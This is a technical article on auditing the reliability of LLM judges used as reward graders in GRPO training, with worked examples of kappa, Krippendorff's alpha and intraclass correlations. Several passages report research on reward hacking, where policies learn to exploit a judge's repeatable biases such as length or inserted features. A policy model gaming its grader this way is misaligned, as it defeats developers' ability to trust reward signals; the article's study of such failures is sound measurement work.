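# Measuring the reliability of reward graders before reinforcement learning

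## What a reward grader is and what makes one reliable

In reinforcement learning for language models, the model being trained (the policy) writes responses, a grader gives each one a numerical score (the reward), and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more likely. When a task has a checkable answer, as in arithmetic or short programs, the grader can be code that compares the answer with a key or runs tests. Medical advice and essays have no key, so developers usually have another language model, called a judge, score them using written instructions.

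Judges make mistakes, and a judge may give the same response two different scores. Developers can measure how often this happens before training by testing the grader on a fixed collection of responses set aside for this purpose, called the audit set. Most of the statistics they use come from psychometrics, the study of tests that measure people's abilities and attitudes.

### One training step

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, describe a training method called RuscaRL in enough detail to follow a single step. In their main medical experiments the policy is a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the judge is a larger relative, Qwen3-32B. Each step takes 64 prompts, and the policy writes eight responses to each one. Those eight form a response group. (RuscaRL also shows the policy parts of the scoring scheme as hints early in training, which changes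 the responses but not how the judge scores them.)

The scoring scheme is a rubric, a list of criteria that are each worth some points. For the prompt "Can you introduce the idea of reinforcement learning?", the paper's example rubric gives 3 points for a step-by-step analysis with a complete structure and 6 for explaining the key elements (agent, environment, reward), and subtracts 7 if the response confuses the roles of environment and reward. The judge reads the conversation, the response and one criterion, then returns a short explanation and a verdict of true or false. For a criterion with several parts, "true" means that the response meets all of them. For a penalty, such as the third criterion here, "true" means that the response contains the error.

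The verdicts then become a single reward. For a prompt $x$ and a response $o$,

$$r(x,o)=\frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k,0)}$$

where $w_k$ is the number of points for criterion $k$, and $z_k$ is 1 if the verdict is true and 0 if it is false. Only the positive points count in the denominator, which is 9 here. A perfect response gets 1, and a response with enough faults can fall below zero.

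Next comes the comparison within the group. RuscaRL uses GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which gives each response an advantage, the signed weight that it will carry in the update:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

Suppose the judge returned these verdicts on eight responses to the example prompt:

| Response | Structure (+3) | Key elements (+6) | Confusion (−7) | Reward | Advantage |
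|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | true | true | false | 1.00 | +1.23 |
| 3, 4, 5 | false | true | false | 0.67 | +0.31 |
| 6 | true | false | false | 0.33 | −0.62 |
| 7 | true | true | true | 0.22 | −0.93 |
| 8 | false | true | true | −0.11 | −1.85 |

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response has the same advantage as the response. The optimiser raises the probability of the tokens in responses 1 to 5 and lowers it for the other three, and a clipping rule limits how much one update can change these probabilities. Training then moves on to the next 64 prompts.

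Because the mean is subtracted, training uses the differences between the rewards for responses to the same prompt. A judge that takes 0.1 off every response does no damage, because the mean drops by the same 0.1. If all eight rewards are equal, every difference from the mean is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, their survey of 58 studies of grader error, that some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation. Those versions still subtract the mean.

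### True score and error

A language model usually samples its output, so a second call with the same response and criterion can return the opposite verdict. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore writes each verdict as a random draw from the judge. In the table above, if another call on response 1 returned "true" for the confusion criterion, the response's reward would drop from 1.00 to 0.22 and its advantage from +1.23 to −0.71. The optimiser would then make that response less likely instead of more likely.

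Classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century, deals with exam marks that wobble in the same way. It writes an observed score $X$ as a true score plus an error:

$$X = T + E$$

$T$ is the average score that the response would get over endless repetitions of the measurement, and $E$ is the distance of one particular score from that average. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the variances of the two parts add up. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, defines reliability as the true-score share of the total:

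$$\text{reliability}=\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

If a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.15 and the true scores across a whole audit set have a standard deviation of 0.30, reliability is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.0225), or 0.8. Responses to a single prompt tend to resemble each other, so their true scores vary less. If the standard deviation of those scores is just 0.15, reliability falls to 0.5, even though the judge's errors are no larger. GRPO uses only the differences between responses to the same prompt, so the lower figure is the one that matters for training.

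The name "true score" is misleading because $T$ is the long-run average of the scores this judge gives, which may not be correct. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) write a judge's score as the sum of the quality that the designer cares about, a bias that depends on features of the response, and noise. In $X = T + E$, only the noise belongs to $E$. The bias recurs on every call, so it is part of $T$ and counts towards reliability.

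Random error changes from call to call, so averaging reduces it. In the example, averaging four calls per response instead of using one cuts the error variance to a quarter and raises the within-prompt reliability from 0.5 to 0.8. Systematic error repeats in every call, so averaging leaves it unchanged.

Reinforcement learning researchers distinguish systematic from random errors slightly differently. Gupta and Joshi call an error systematic if a feature of the response triggers it, such as a certain word or the answer's layout, and random if, among equally correct responses, it is unrelated to the response or the prompt. The two definitions usually agree, but they differ when a judge misreads one particular sentence the same way every time. A second call will not reveal that error because it repeats, but it has no pattern that a policy could learn to exploit. Gupta and Joshi find that such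 unexploitable errors affect training much as noise does.

Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studied graders that consistently give the wrong reward to outputs with a certain property and found that training slowed, stalled or collapsed, depending on the type of error. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that a policy can exaggerate the pattern in its grader's errors. When a judge was only less confident in some kind of correct answer, the trained model could end up refusing to give it.

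### What three checks can detect

Each common check on an audit set changes one thing about the measurement and keeps the rest fixed, so it can detect only errors that depend on that thing.

The simplest test of a grader's reliability is to score the same response again. Zhang and colleagues ran the judge five times on each pair of response and criterion, using the same settings, and averaged the agreement over the ten possible pairs of runs. This measures the randomness of sampling but misses any error the judge repeats every time. A developer can also raise the agreement without improving the judge, by setting the sampling temperature to zero so that the model always picks its most likely output. A judge that was almost evenly split between two verdicts then gives the same one each time, and that verdict may well be wrong.

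Comparing several judges on the same responses reveals biases peculiar to one model, including those that repeat on every call, but misses biases the judges share. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), which tested judges on 1,248 human-reviewed decisions about citations, treats low agreement between judges as a sign of a noisy reward. But low agreement doesn't necessarily mean the reward is noisy, because a training run normally uses one judge, and a judge that disagrees with all the others may still give the same verdict on every call. Disagreement shows that at least one judge is wrong but not which one, and the paper relies on human adjudication for the contested cases.

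The third check is for judges that read two responses and pick the better one. Reversing the order of the responses exposes position bias, a tendency to favour whichever response comes first (or second). Position bias is systematic, so repeating the comparison in the same order will not reveal it. Average accuracy may not reveal it either, because, as Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter explains, if the better response comes first half of the time, favouring the first one helps as often as it hurts. Swapping the order makes a biased judge change its pick, and this happens more often as the bias gets stronger. The swap does not detect biases unrelated to position. It also does not apply to a judge like RuscaRL's, which reads one response at a time.

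### Reliable and wrong

A judge that awards a tenth of a point for every hundred words would pass three reliability checks, even though its scores contain no direct information about whether the medical advice in a response is any good. It gives a response the same score every time, so its test-retest reliability is perfect. It agrees completely with a second judge that rewards length in the same way. When it compares two responses, it picks the longer one regardless of their order.

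A grader that consistently prefers longer responses can be reliable, but it lacks validity, the degree to which a score measures the quality it is meant to measure. The Stanford chapter illustrates the distinction between reliability and validity with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. This example understates the problem for GRPO, which removes any constant offset by subtracting the group mean. A preference for length remains after the subtraction because responses to the same prompt differ in length, so the longest of the eight responses gets the largest advantage every time.

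The length judge is only a slight exaggeration. Wang and colleagues list verbosity among the preferences that earlier studies found in judges, and they cite rubric-trained systems that ran into length bias. Code can also be consistently wrong, because a fixed rule gives the same verdict on the same answer every time. A checker that compares strings will always reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the key.

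Wang and colleagues also tested how a stable bias affects training. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the judge's score whenever a response contained a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise, and trained a small policy on the sum. In six of eight settings, the policy learned to produce the feature, and the biased score kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. The bonus was artificial and large (a score above 0.5 already counted as success), so the result shows that a policy can find a repeatable bias, but not how quickly it would find a natural one.

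The textbook rule that an unreliable measure cannot be valid, because a score that changes every time is not measuring anything, is fair for a single exam mark. It applies less strictly to training, which adds up a great many scores. A grader that is right seven times in ten on every criterion still gives the better response a higher score on average.

### Why the check comes before training

Zhou and colleagues count about 5,888 judge calls in every training step, based on 64 prompts, eight responses to each and an average of 11.5 criteria per rubric. They go through their medical training set of 4,500 prompts five times, so one run produces roughly two million verdicts, more than anyone will read. They compared candidate judges against expert annotations covering 940 criteria, about a sixth of the number of verdicts the judge gives in a single step.

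A lighter judge is also always tempting because it shortens training. The judge calls took about 60 of the 115 seconds in each step, more than writing the responses and updating the policy combined, and a lighter judge cut that to 18 seconds. An audit before the run gives some idea of how much less reliable the lighter judge might be.

Grader errors are harder to see once training is under way. The average reward, the obvious thing to watch, comes from the same grader whose reliability is in doubt. As Wang and colleagues point out, true quality is usually unobservable in such a run, so a rising score could mean better responses or a policy that has found a weakness in the judge. The policy also changes throughout training, which changes the responses being scored. In a fixed audit set the responses stay the same, so any difference between two scores for the same response comes from the measurement.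 GRPO doesn't protect against grader errors because, as Gupta and Joshi note, it amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including wrong answers.

The drawback of fixed responses is that the policy will soon write different ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that accuracy measured before training is a poor predictor of how accurate a grader stays during it, and they recommend reporting its error rates on the policy's own outputs at both the start and the end of a run. Zhang and colleagues built their test set from responses collected during training. These are closer to the responses the grader will score, but a developer can only collect them after starting at least one run.

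## The agreement coefficients, computed on one small audit

Several coefficients can summarise how well two sets of scores agree, and the choice between them can change an audit's outcome. On one set of ten scores, Cohen's kappa is below zero while an intraclass correlation is 1, the maximum.

Suppose a judge scores five responses to the same prompt out of ten, giving them 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5. A developer audits the judge in two ways. A different judge scores the same responses for the strict-judge audit, and the original judge scores them again for the repeat audit.

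| Response | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Strict judge | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Original judge, repeated | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

The strict judge takes one mark off every response, so the order doesn't change. The repeat changes four of the five scores by one mark, some up and some down, so that D overtakes E as the best response and C replaces A as the worst.

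### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of responses that receive the same score both times. It is 0% in the strict-judge audit and 20% in the repeat audit, where only B keeps its score. It works for any categories, including the true-or-false verdicts of a rubric judge, but some of the agreement it counts may be due to chance.

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives an example in which two observers label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six. One observer used 0 for eight items and the other used it for six. Two people labelling at random with those frequencies would both choose 0 on 48% of items and both choose 1 on 8%, so they would agree on 56%, only slightly less than the observed 60%.

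Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, a review of agreement measures, credit it to Jacob Cohen, who introduced it in 1960 for two raters sorting items into unordered categories. The formula is

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater labelled at random while keeping their own frequencies. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The two observers get (0.60 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or 0.09.

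In the repeat audit, both runs contain one 2, two 3s, one 4 and one 5. Expected agreement is therefore 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.28, and kappa is (0.20 − 0.28) / 0.72 = −0.11. In the strict-judge audit, 2, 3 and 4 are the only marks that both judges gave. Expected agreement is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.20, and kappa is (0 − 0.20) / 0.80 = −0.25.

Both values indicate worse-than-chance agreement, which makes no sense for scores that never differ by more than one mark. Kappa treats marks as unordered categories, so it counts a 4 against a 5 as a full disagreement, the same as a 4 against a 10.

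Cohen's weighted kappa, from 1968, weights each disagreement by its size. With quadratic weights, it equals 1 − D/E, where D is the average squared difference between the two scores of a response, and E is the average squared difference when every original score is paired with every second score. That gives 1 − 1/3.08 = 0.68 for the strict-judge audit and 1 − 0.8/2.08 = 0.62 for the repeat audit. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that this version of kappa estimates the intraclass correlation, so it belongs with the coefficients for numerical scores.

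### Kappa when nearly all verdicts are the same

Plain kappa suits rubric verdicts because they are categories, but it can be low despite high agreement when one verdict dominates. In each of two cases, two judges give verdicts on 100 criteria and agree on 90. The verdicts are balanced between true and false in the first case, and nearly all are true in the second.

| | Balanced: second judge true | Balanced: second judge false | Lopsided: second judge true | Lopsided: second judge false |
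|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge true | 45 | 5 | 88 | 5 |
| First judge false | 5 | 45 | 5 | 2 |

With balanced verdicts, each judge says "true" half the time. Expected agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, and kappa is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. With lopsided verdicts, each judge says "true" 93% of the time. Expected agreement rises to 0.93² + 0.07² = 0.87, so agreement can exceed chance by at most 0.13, and kappa drops to 0.23.

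Statisticians often call this a paradox, because the judges agree just as often in both cases. The low value is still a fair warning for training. A criterion that every response in a group meets has no effect on the advantages, so the rare "false" verdicts distinguish one response from another. In the lopsided case, at least one judge returned "false" on 12 criteria, and both did on only 2 of them.

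But kappa can also drop when the judges are no less accurate. Suppose that two judges each return the correct verdict 95% of the time, whichever verdict is correct, and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on about 90.5% of criteria, however many the responses actually meet. But the expected kappa is 0.81 if the responses meet half of the criteria, 0.45 if they meet 95%, and only 0.14 if they meet 99%. So a developer who compares two judges by their kappas should use the same audit set for both, and a published kappa means little without the share of "true" verdicts in its audit set.

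### Krippendorff's alpha

Klaus Krippendorff proposed his alpha in 1970. It grew out of content analysis, the branch of social science in which trained readers sort texts into categories, and it starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between scores given to the same response, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the scores were unrelated to the responses. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

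What counts as disagreement depends on a distance between two scores $c$ and $k$, which the user picks to fit the data. Three of the distances that Krippendorff defines are common in audits of graders:

- Nominal distance, for unordered categories, is 0 if the scores match and 1 if they don't.
- Interval distance, for numerical scores with equal steps, is $(c-k)^2$.
- Ordinal distance, for ranks, depends on how many scores in the data lie between the two. It is $\left(\sum_{g=c}^{k} n_g-\frac{n_c+n_k}{2}\right)^2$, where $n_g$ is how often score $g$ occurs.

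When every response has exactly two scores, the calculation reduces to

$$\alpha=1-(n-1)\,\frac{\sum \text{distances within responses}}{\sum \text{distances between all pairs of scores}}$$

where $n$ is the total number of scores, ten in both audits. With interval distances, the five responses in the strict-judge audit contribute 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5 to the top sum. The ten scores can form 45 pairs, and the squared differences over all of these add up to 129. In the repeat audit the top sum is 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 and the bottom sum is 104. This gives

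$$\alpha_{\text{strict}}=1-\frac{9\times 5}{129}=0.651 \qquad \alpha_{\text{repeat}}=1-\frac{9\times 4}{104}=0.654$$

Alpha is almost the same for the audit that preserved the order of the responses and the one that scrambled it. The interval distance squares each difference, which removes its sign, so five differences in the same direction produce a similar alpha to four in mixed directions.

Changing alpha's distance function does not help much. With nominal distances, alpha is −0.18 for the strict judge and exactly 0 for the repeat. With ordinal distances, it is 0.65 and 0.69 respectively. The repeat has the higher ordinal alpha because few of its scores are as high as 4 or 5. This puts those two marks closer together than 2 and 3, so swapping D and E lowers alpha less. That weighting is sensible for ranks, but there is no reason for a swap at the top to matter less in training.

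The choice of distance can still change alpha a lot. In one of Krippendorff's worked examples, four observers label twelve items on a scale from 1 to 5. The same labels give an alpha of 0.743 with nominal distances, 0.815 with ordinal and 0.849 with interval. An alpha reported without its distance is therefore hard to interpret.

Unlike kappa, alpha works with any number of raters and with missing labels, which is useful when some judge calls return nothing that a program can read. In the example with four observers, seven of the 48 labels are missing. Alpha also handles differences in strictness more sensibly. If two judges agree on 60 of 100 verdicts and each says "true" 50 times, both coefficients are 0.20. If one judge says "true" 70 times and the other only 30, with the same 60 agreements, kappa's expected agreement falls from 0.50 to 0.42 and kappa rises to 0.31. Kappa thus gives the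 pair a higher score for having different standards. Alpha stays at 0.20 because it calculates chance agreement from both judges' pooled verdicts.

### Intraclass correlation

The reliability of numerical scores is the share of their variance that comes from differences in true scores. Most psychometric studies report it as an intraclass correlation (ICC). Shrout and Fleiss (*Intraclass Correlations*, 1979) describe six versions of the ICC and complain that researchers often don't report which one they used.

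All six start from an analysis of variance. With $n$ responses and $k$ scores for each, it produces three numbers, called mean squares:

- BMS, the between-responses mean square, is the variance of the responses' average scores, multiplied by $k$.
- JMS, the between-judges mean square, is the variance of the judges' average scores, multiplied by $n$.
- EMS, the error mean square, is the variation that remains after accounting for the averages of responses and judges.

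In the strict-judge audit, the responses average 1.5, 2.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. The variance of these averages is 1.3, and BMS is twice that, 2.6, because there are two judges. The judges average 3.4 and 2.4, which have a variance of 0.5, and JMS is five times that, 2.5, because there are five responses. The strict judge scores every response exactly one mark lower than the other judge, so there is no residual variation and EMS is 0.

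In the repeat audit, the responses average 2.5, 3, 2.5, 4.5 and 4.5, which gives a BMS of 2.1. Both runs average 3.4, so JMS is 0. With two scores per response, EMS is half the variance of the differences between them. The differences are +1, 0, −1, +1 and −1, which have a variance of 1, so EMS is 0.5.

The ICC for consistency, which Shrout and Fleiss call ICC(3,1), leaves the judges' averages out:

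$$\text{ICC(3,1)}=\frac{\text{BMS}-\text{EMS}}{\text{BMS}+(k-1)\,\text{EMS}}$$

It is 2.6 / 2.6 = 1.00 for the strict judge and 1.6 / 2.6 = 0.62 for the repeat. The ICC for absolute agreement, ICC(2,1), adds a penalty for differences in strictness:

$$\text{ICC(2,1)}=\frac{\text{BMS}-\text{EMS}}{\text{BMS}+(k-1)\,\text{EMS}+\frac{k}{n}(\text{JMS}-\text{EMS})}$$

The penalty for the strict judge is 2/5 × 2.5 = 1, which lowers the coefficient to 2.6 / 3.6 = 0.72. For the repeat, the penalty is 2/5 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.2, so the coefficient is 1.6 / 2.4 = 0.67.

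The negative penalty is a result of the small sample, not a mistake. Random errors of this size would normally leave the two runs with slightly different averages, but here the averages happen to be identical, so the formula estimates a variance in strictness below zero. As a result, absolute agreement comes out higher than consistency, even though it is the more demanding standard.

The *icc* entry in the manual for Stata, a statistics program, recommends a simpler one-way model when the raters have no systematic differences. This should be true of repeated calls to the same judge under the same settings. The one-way coefficient, ICC(1,1), puts all variation among the scores for a response into a single error term. It is 0.68 for both the repeat audit and the strict-judge audit, but the one-way model is wrong for the strict-judge audit because it mixes strictness with noise.

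| Coefficient | Data it suits | Strict judge | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Categories, if chance agreement is no concern | 0% | 20% |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, unordered categories | −0.25 | −0.11 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | Two raters, ordered categories | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Alpha, nominal | Any number of raters, unordered categories | −0.18 | 0.00 |
| Alpha, ordinal | Any number of raters, ranks | 0.65 | 0.69 |
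| Alpha, interval | Any number of raters, numerical scores | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | Numerical scores whose level matters | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| ICC, consistency | Numerical scores compared only with each other | 1.00 | 0.62 |

The consistency ICC is the only coefficient in the table that clearly separates the two audits. The versions of the ICC can differ even more in real data. In Shrout and Fleiss's example, where four judges rate six targets, the one-way ICC is 0.17, the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.29 and the consistency ICC is 0.71. These values differ mainly because the judges have very different average ratings.

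### Which coefficient matches the training signal

Under GRPO, the three sets of scores give the five responses these advantages:

| Response | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | −1.37 | −0.39 | −0.39 | +0.59 | +1.57 |
| Strict judge | −1.37 | −0.39 | −0.39 | +0.59 | +1.57 |
| Original judge, repeated | −0.39 | −0.39 | −1.37 | +1.57 | +0.59 |

The strict judge would train the policy exactly as the original judge would, because subtracting the mean removes the one-mark difference between them. A consistency ICC of 1.00 correctly reflects this. An alpha of 0.65 or a kappa of −0.25 would lead a developer to reject a good substitute.

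With the repeated scores, training pushes the policy most strongly towards D instead of E, and most strongly away from C instead of A. The damage is limited, since no advantage changes sign and D and E are still the two responses that become more likely. But E now gets little more than a third of its earlier weight, purely because of when the judge scored it.

Psychometricians have argued about whether a measure that ignores strictness should be called reliability. Shrout and Fleiss report that John Bartko wanted to restrict the term to absolute agreement when the measurements come from raters. They considered this restriction unwarranted and possibly misleading. As a counterexample, they describe a study in which one judge does all the ratings and the researcher correlates them with another variable. The judge's average level has no effect on the correlation, so consistency is the right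 index. The same reasoning applies to a GRPO group scored by a single judge.

The consistency ICC does not match GRPO exactly, because it still penalises a difference in spread. If a judge gave the five responses 1, 3, 3, 5 and 7, with gaps twice as wide as the original judge's, the consistency ICC between the two would be 0.80. The advantages would again be identical, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In the versions of GRPO that skip this division, the wider gaps would double every advantage, so the lower ICC is appropriate.

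Strictness matters again when different graders score responses in the same group. Shrout and Fleiss make the same distinction for human judges who each rate a separate sample. If the researcher analyses each judge's ratings separately, consistency is enough. If the researcher pools the ratings, differences in strictness add to the error, and absolute agreement is the right index. Suppose a training system sends responses A, B and C to the original judge and, to save time, sends D and E to the strict one. The scores become 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4. D is now level with B and C, and its advantage falls from +0.59 to zero. Sending each group to a single judge would avoid the problem, because each group has its own mean.

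A fixed pass mark has a similar effect. If the reward is 1 for a score of at least 4 and 0 otherwise, the original judge passes D and E while the strict judge passes only E. D's advantage falls from +1.22 to −0.50, so the optimiser suppresses a response that it would have reinforced under the original judge. With a pass mark of 5, the strict judge fails all five responses, and the policy learns nothing from the group. A developer who uses pass marks should therefore look at absolute agreement or, better, agreement between the pass-or-fail verdicts, because a coefficient for the raw scores doesn't show how many scores lie close to the mark.

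### Averaging several scores

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much reliability a developer gains by averaging several scores. Stata traces it to two papers of 1910, one by Charles Spearman and one by William Brown. If a single score has reliability $\rho$, the average of $m$ scores has reliability

$$\rho_m=\frac{m\rho}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

For the repeat audit, $\rho$ is 0.615 on the consistency ICC, and averaging two runs gives 1.23 / 1.615 = 0.76. Shrout and Fleiss provide a direct formula for the consistency of an average of $k$ scores, ICC(3,k) = (BMS − EMS) / BMS. It assumes that no judge is especially harsh or lenient towards particular responses. Here it gives 1.6 / 2.1, which is also 0.76. The matching formula for absolute agreement is

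$$\text{ICC(2,k)}=\frac{\text{BMS}-\text{EMS}}{\text{BMS}+(\text{JMS}-\text{EMS})/n}$$

and it gives 0.84 for the strict-judge audit and 0.80 for the repeat.

Turned around, the Spearman-Brown formula tells a developer how many scores to average for a target reliability $\rho^*$:

$$m=\frac{\rho^*(1-\rho)}{\rho(1-\rho^*)}$$

Raising reliability from 0.615 to 0.80 requires averaging three scores (2.5, rounded up), and reaching 0.90 requires six. Each added score improves reliability less than the one before, but still requires another judge call. Calling the judge three times for every verdict would raise RuscaRL's 5,888 judge calls per training step to more than 17,000. Less reliable graders need far more scores. In Stata's example, a single rating has a reliability of 0.17, and reaching 0.90 would require averaging the ratings of 44 judges.

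The prediction holds only for the kind of variation that the audit measured. The figure from a repeat audit predicts the gain from calling the same judge more often, while the figure from comparing different judges predicts the gain from adding judges to a panel. The formula also assumes that the errors in the scores being averaged are unrelated.

Averaging can also make a reported reliability misleading. Shrout and Fleiss describe a 1972 study of interpersonal warmth that correctly reported a reliability of 0.90 for the average rating of 30 observers, but then drew conclusions about single observers, whose reliability was below 0.30. A grader audit can make the same mistake if it reports the ICC for an average of five calls when the training run makes only one call per response. The reported ICC is then too high for the reward that the policy will receive. Shrout and Fleiss advise reporting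 both the single-rating and average-rating reliabilities in such cases.

### Where the customary cutoffs come from

Most papers that report these coefficients also label the result with a term such as "good" or "substantial", based on a few rules of thumb.

| Coefficient | Customary reading | Proposed by | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha | From 0.80, reliable; 0.667 to 0.80, tentative conclusions only; below 0.667, discard | Krippendorff | Content analysis |
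| ICC | Below 0.5, poor; 0.5 to 0.75, moderate; 0.75 to 0.9, good; above 0.9, excellent | Koo and Li, 2016 | Clinical measurement |
| Kappa | Below 0, poor; to 0.20, slight; to 0.40, fair; to 0.60, moderate; to 0.80, substantial; above 0.80, almost perfect | Landis and Koch, 1977 | Studies of observer agreement |

A social scientist can use Krippendorff's rule to judge whether readers' labels for a set of texts are good enough to support a conclusion. Krippendorff did not mean it as a universal standard, and he wanted researchers to set a higher minimum when a mistaken conclusion would have serious consequences.

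The ICC bands come from a guide by Terry Koo and Mae Li that helps clinical researchers choose and report the right version of the coefficient. Shrout and Fleiss used 0.75 and 0.80 as examples of a minimum that an investigator might choose when deciding how many ratings to average, but they didn't set a standard.

The kappa labels have the weakest basis. *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) presented a general statistical method for studies in which several observers classify the same cases, but gave no evidence for the boundaries between its labels. Other writers set different boundaries. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a guide, lists the labels beside Douglas Altman's, and a kappa of 0.70 is "substantial" for Landis and Koch but only "good" for Altman. According to the guide, what counts as good agreement also depends on what the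 assessment is for.

A single cutoff for kappa is also a problem because kappa depends on the number of categories. Roger Bakeman and colleagues considered two observers who are each right 85% of the time and use all categories equally often. Their kappa is 0.49 with two categories, 0.60 with three and 0.69 with ten. On the Landis-Koch scale, their agreement rises from "moderate" to "substantial" although they are no more accurate. A developer could get the same apparent improvement by changing a judge's output from true-or-false to a ten-point scale.

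These rules come from people who wanted to know whether a set of human labels or clinical measurements could support a conclusion. Nobody derived the numbers from the results of training a policy.

The cutoffs work badly on the two small audits. Both have an interval alpha of 0.65, just below 0.667, so Krippendorff's rule would discard both sets of scores, including the pair that produces identical advantages. Under the ICC bands, both audits are "moderate" on absolute agreement. The bands do separate them on consistency, where the strict judge is "excellent" and the repeat is "moderate", but that difference comes from the choice of coefficient rather than the cutoff.

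Five responses are also far too few to tell whether a grader meets a cutoff. For the repeat audit's consistency ICC of 0.62, Shrout and Fleiss's formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.39 to 0.95, which covers every label from "poor" to "excellent". Koo and Li recommended applying their bands to the confidence interval instead of the single estimate.

Larger audits narrow the interval but cost more, especially when the comparison is with human experts. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper way to estimate how well a judge agrees with people. The method first measures the judge's agreement with other language models on the whole collection of texts. It then draws 20 random subsets and sends human annotators the one on which that agreement is closest to its value for the whole collection. Across 15 datasets and four coefficients, including the ICC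 and Krippendorff's alpha, this reduced the average estimation error by 18.7% compared with picking texts at random. The method also beat random selection in about 65% of comparisons when used to decide whether a judge clears a threshold for deployment. The practitioner has to choose that threshold in advance.

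## Scoring the same response again

Many judges often give a different score when they grade the same response again, even with the same prompt and settings. How much the scores vary depends on the judge, what it is scoring and how different the responses are, so a measurement of this variation on one audit set may not hold for another.

### How often judges contradict themselves

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) tested three open models as judges: Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen3-32B (the judge in RuscaRL) and a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. Each judge scored every item three times at a sampling temperature of 0.6. Adding more runs, up to ten, did not significantly change the agreement between a judge's scores. This is expected, because more runs make the estimate of agreement more precise but don't make the judge more consistent.

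One task, from a benchmark called SummaC, was to decide whether a summary was factually consistent with a news article. Another, from MT-Bench, was to decide which of two chatbots had handled a conversation better, with ties allowed. Krippendorff's alpha between the three runs was:

| Judge | SummaC (nominal distance) | MT-Bench (ordinal distance) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.326 | 0.265 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.628 | 0.507 |
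| Qwen 3 | 0.788 | 0.563 |

None of the judges reaches 0.80, Krippendorff's customary minimum, even though each is compared only with itself. Qwen 3, the steadiest judge, gave the same verdict in all three runs for 61.3% of the MT-Bench conversations. In the rest, at most one of the three pairs of runs can match, so two runs agreed at most 74% of the time on average.

The same judge can also be reliable on one quality and unreliable on another. In a third task, the judges rated summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Repeated scores from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 agreed well on coherence and consistency but very poorly on fluency, and Llama 3.1 was unreliable on fluency too. One possible reason is that most machine-written summaries are grammatical, and alpha, like kappa, can be low when nearly all the scores are the same. A developer with a rubric should compute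 agreement for each criterion, since a single figure for the whole rubric can hide a criterion whose scores are mostly noise.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) used fewer items but many more repeats. The audit set had 29 tasks in ten categories, and each task had one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1. Yagubyan measured the flip rate, the share of trials that depart from the judge's most common verdict on that pair.

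The mean flip rate was 13.6%, but few tasks were close to the mean. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and about a third of the tasks never produced a flip. Each judge also had eight tasks with flip rates above 20%, mostly in coding, writing and reasoning. The highest rate was 56%. It could exceed 50% because the judge could also declare a tie, and the most common of the three verdicts received only 44% of the votes.

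Two runs of a judge disagree more often than its flip rate, because either run can give the less common verdict. If a judge picks one answer 80% of the time and the other 20%, its flip rate is 20%, but two runs disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. Yagubyan therefore understates the disagreement by describing the mean flip rate as one verdict in seven changing on a second run. However, Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, and a judge would flip less often if one answer were clearly better.

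### Scoring one answer or choosing between two

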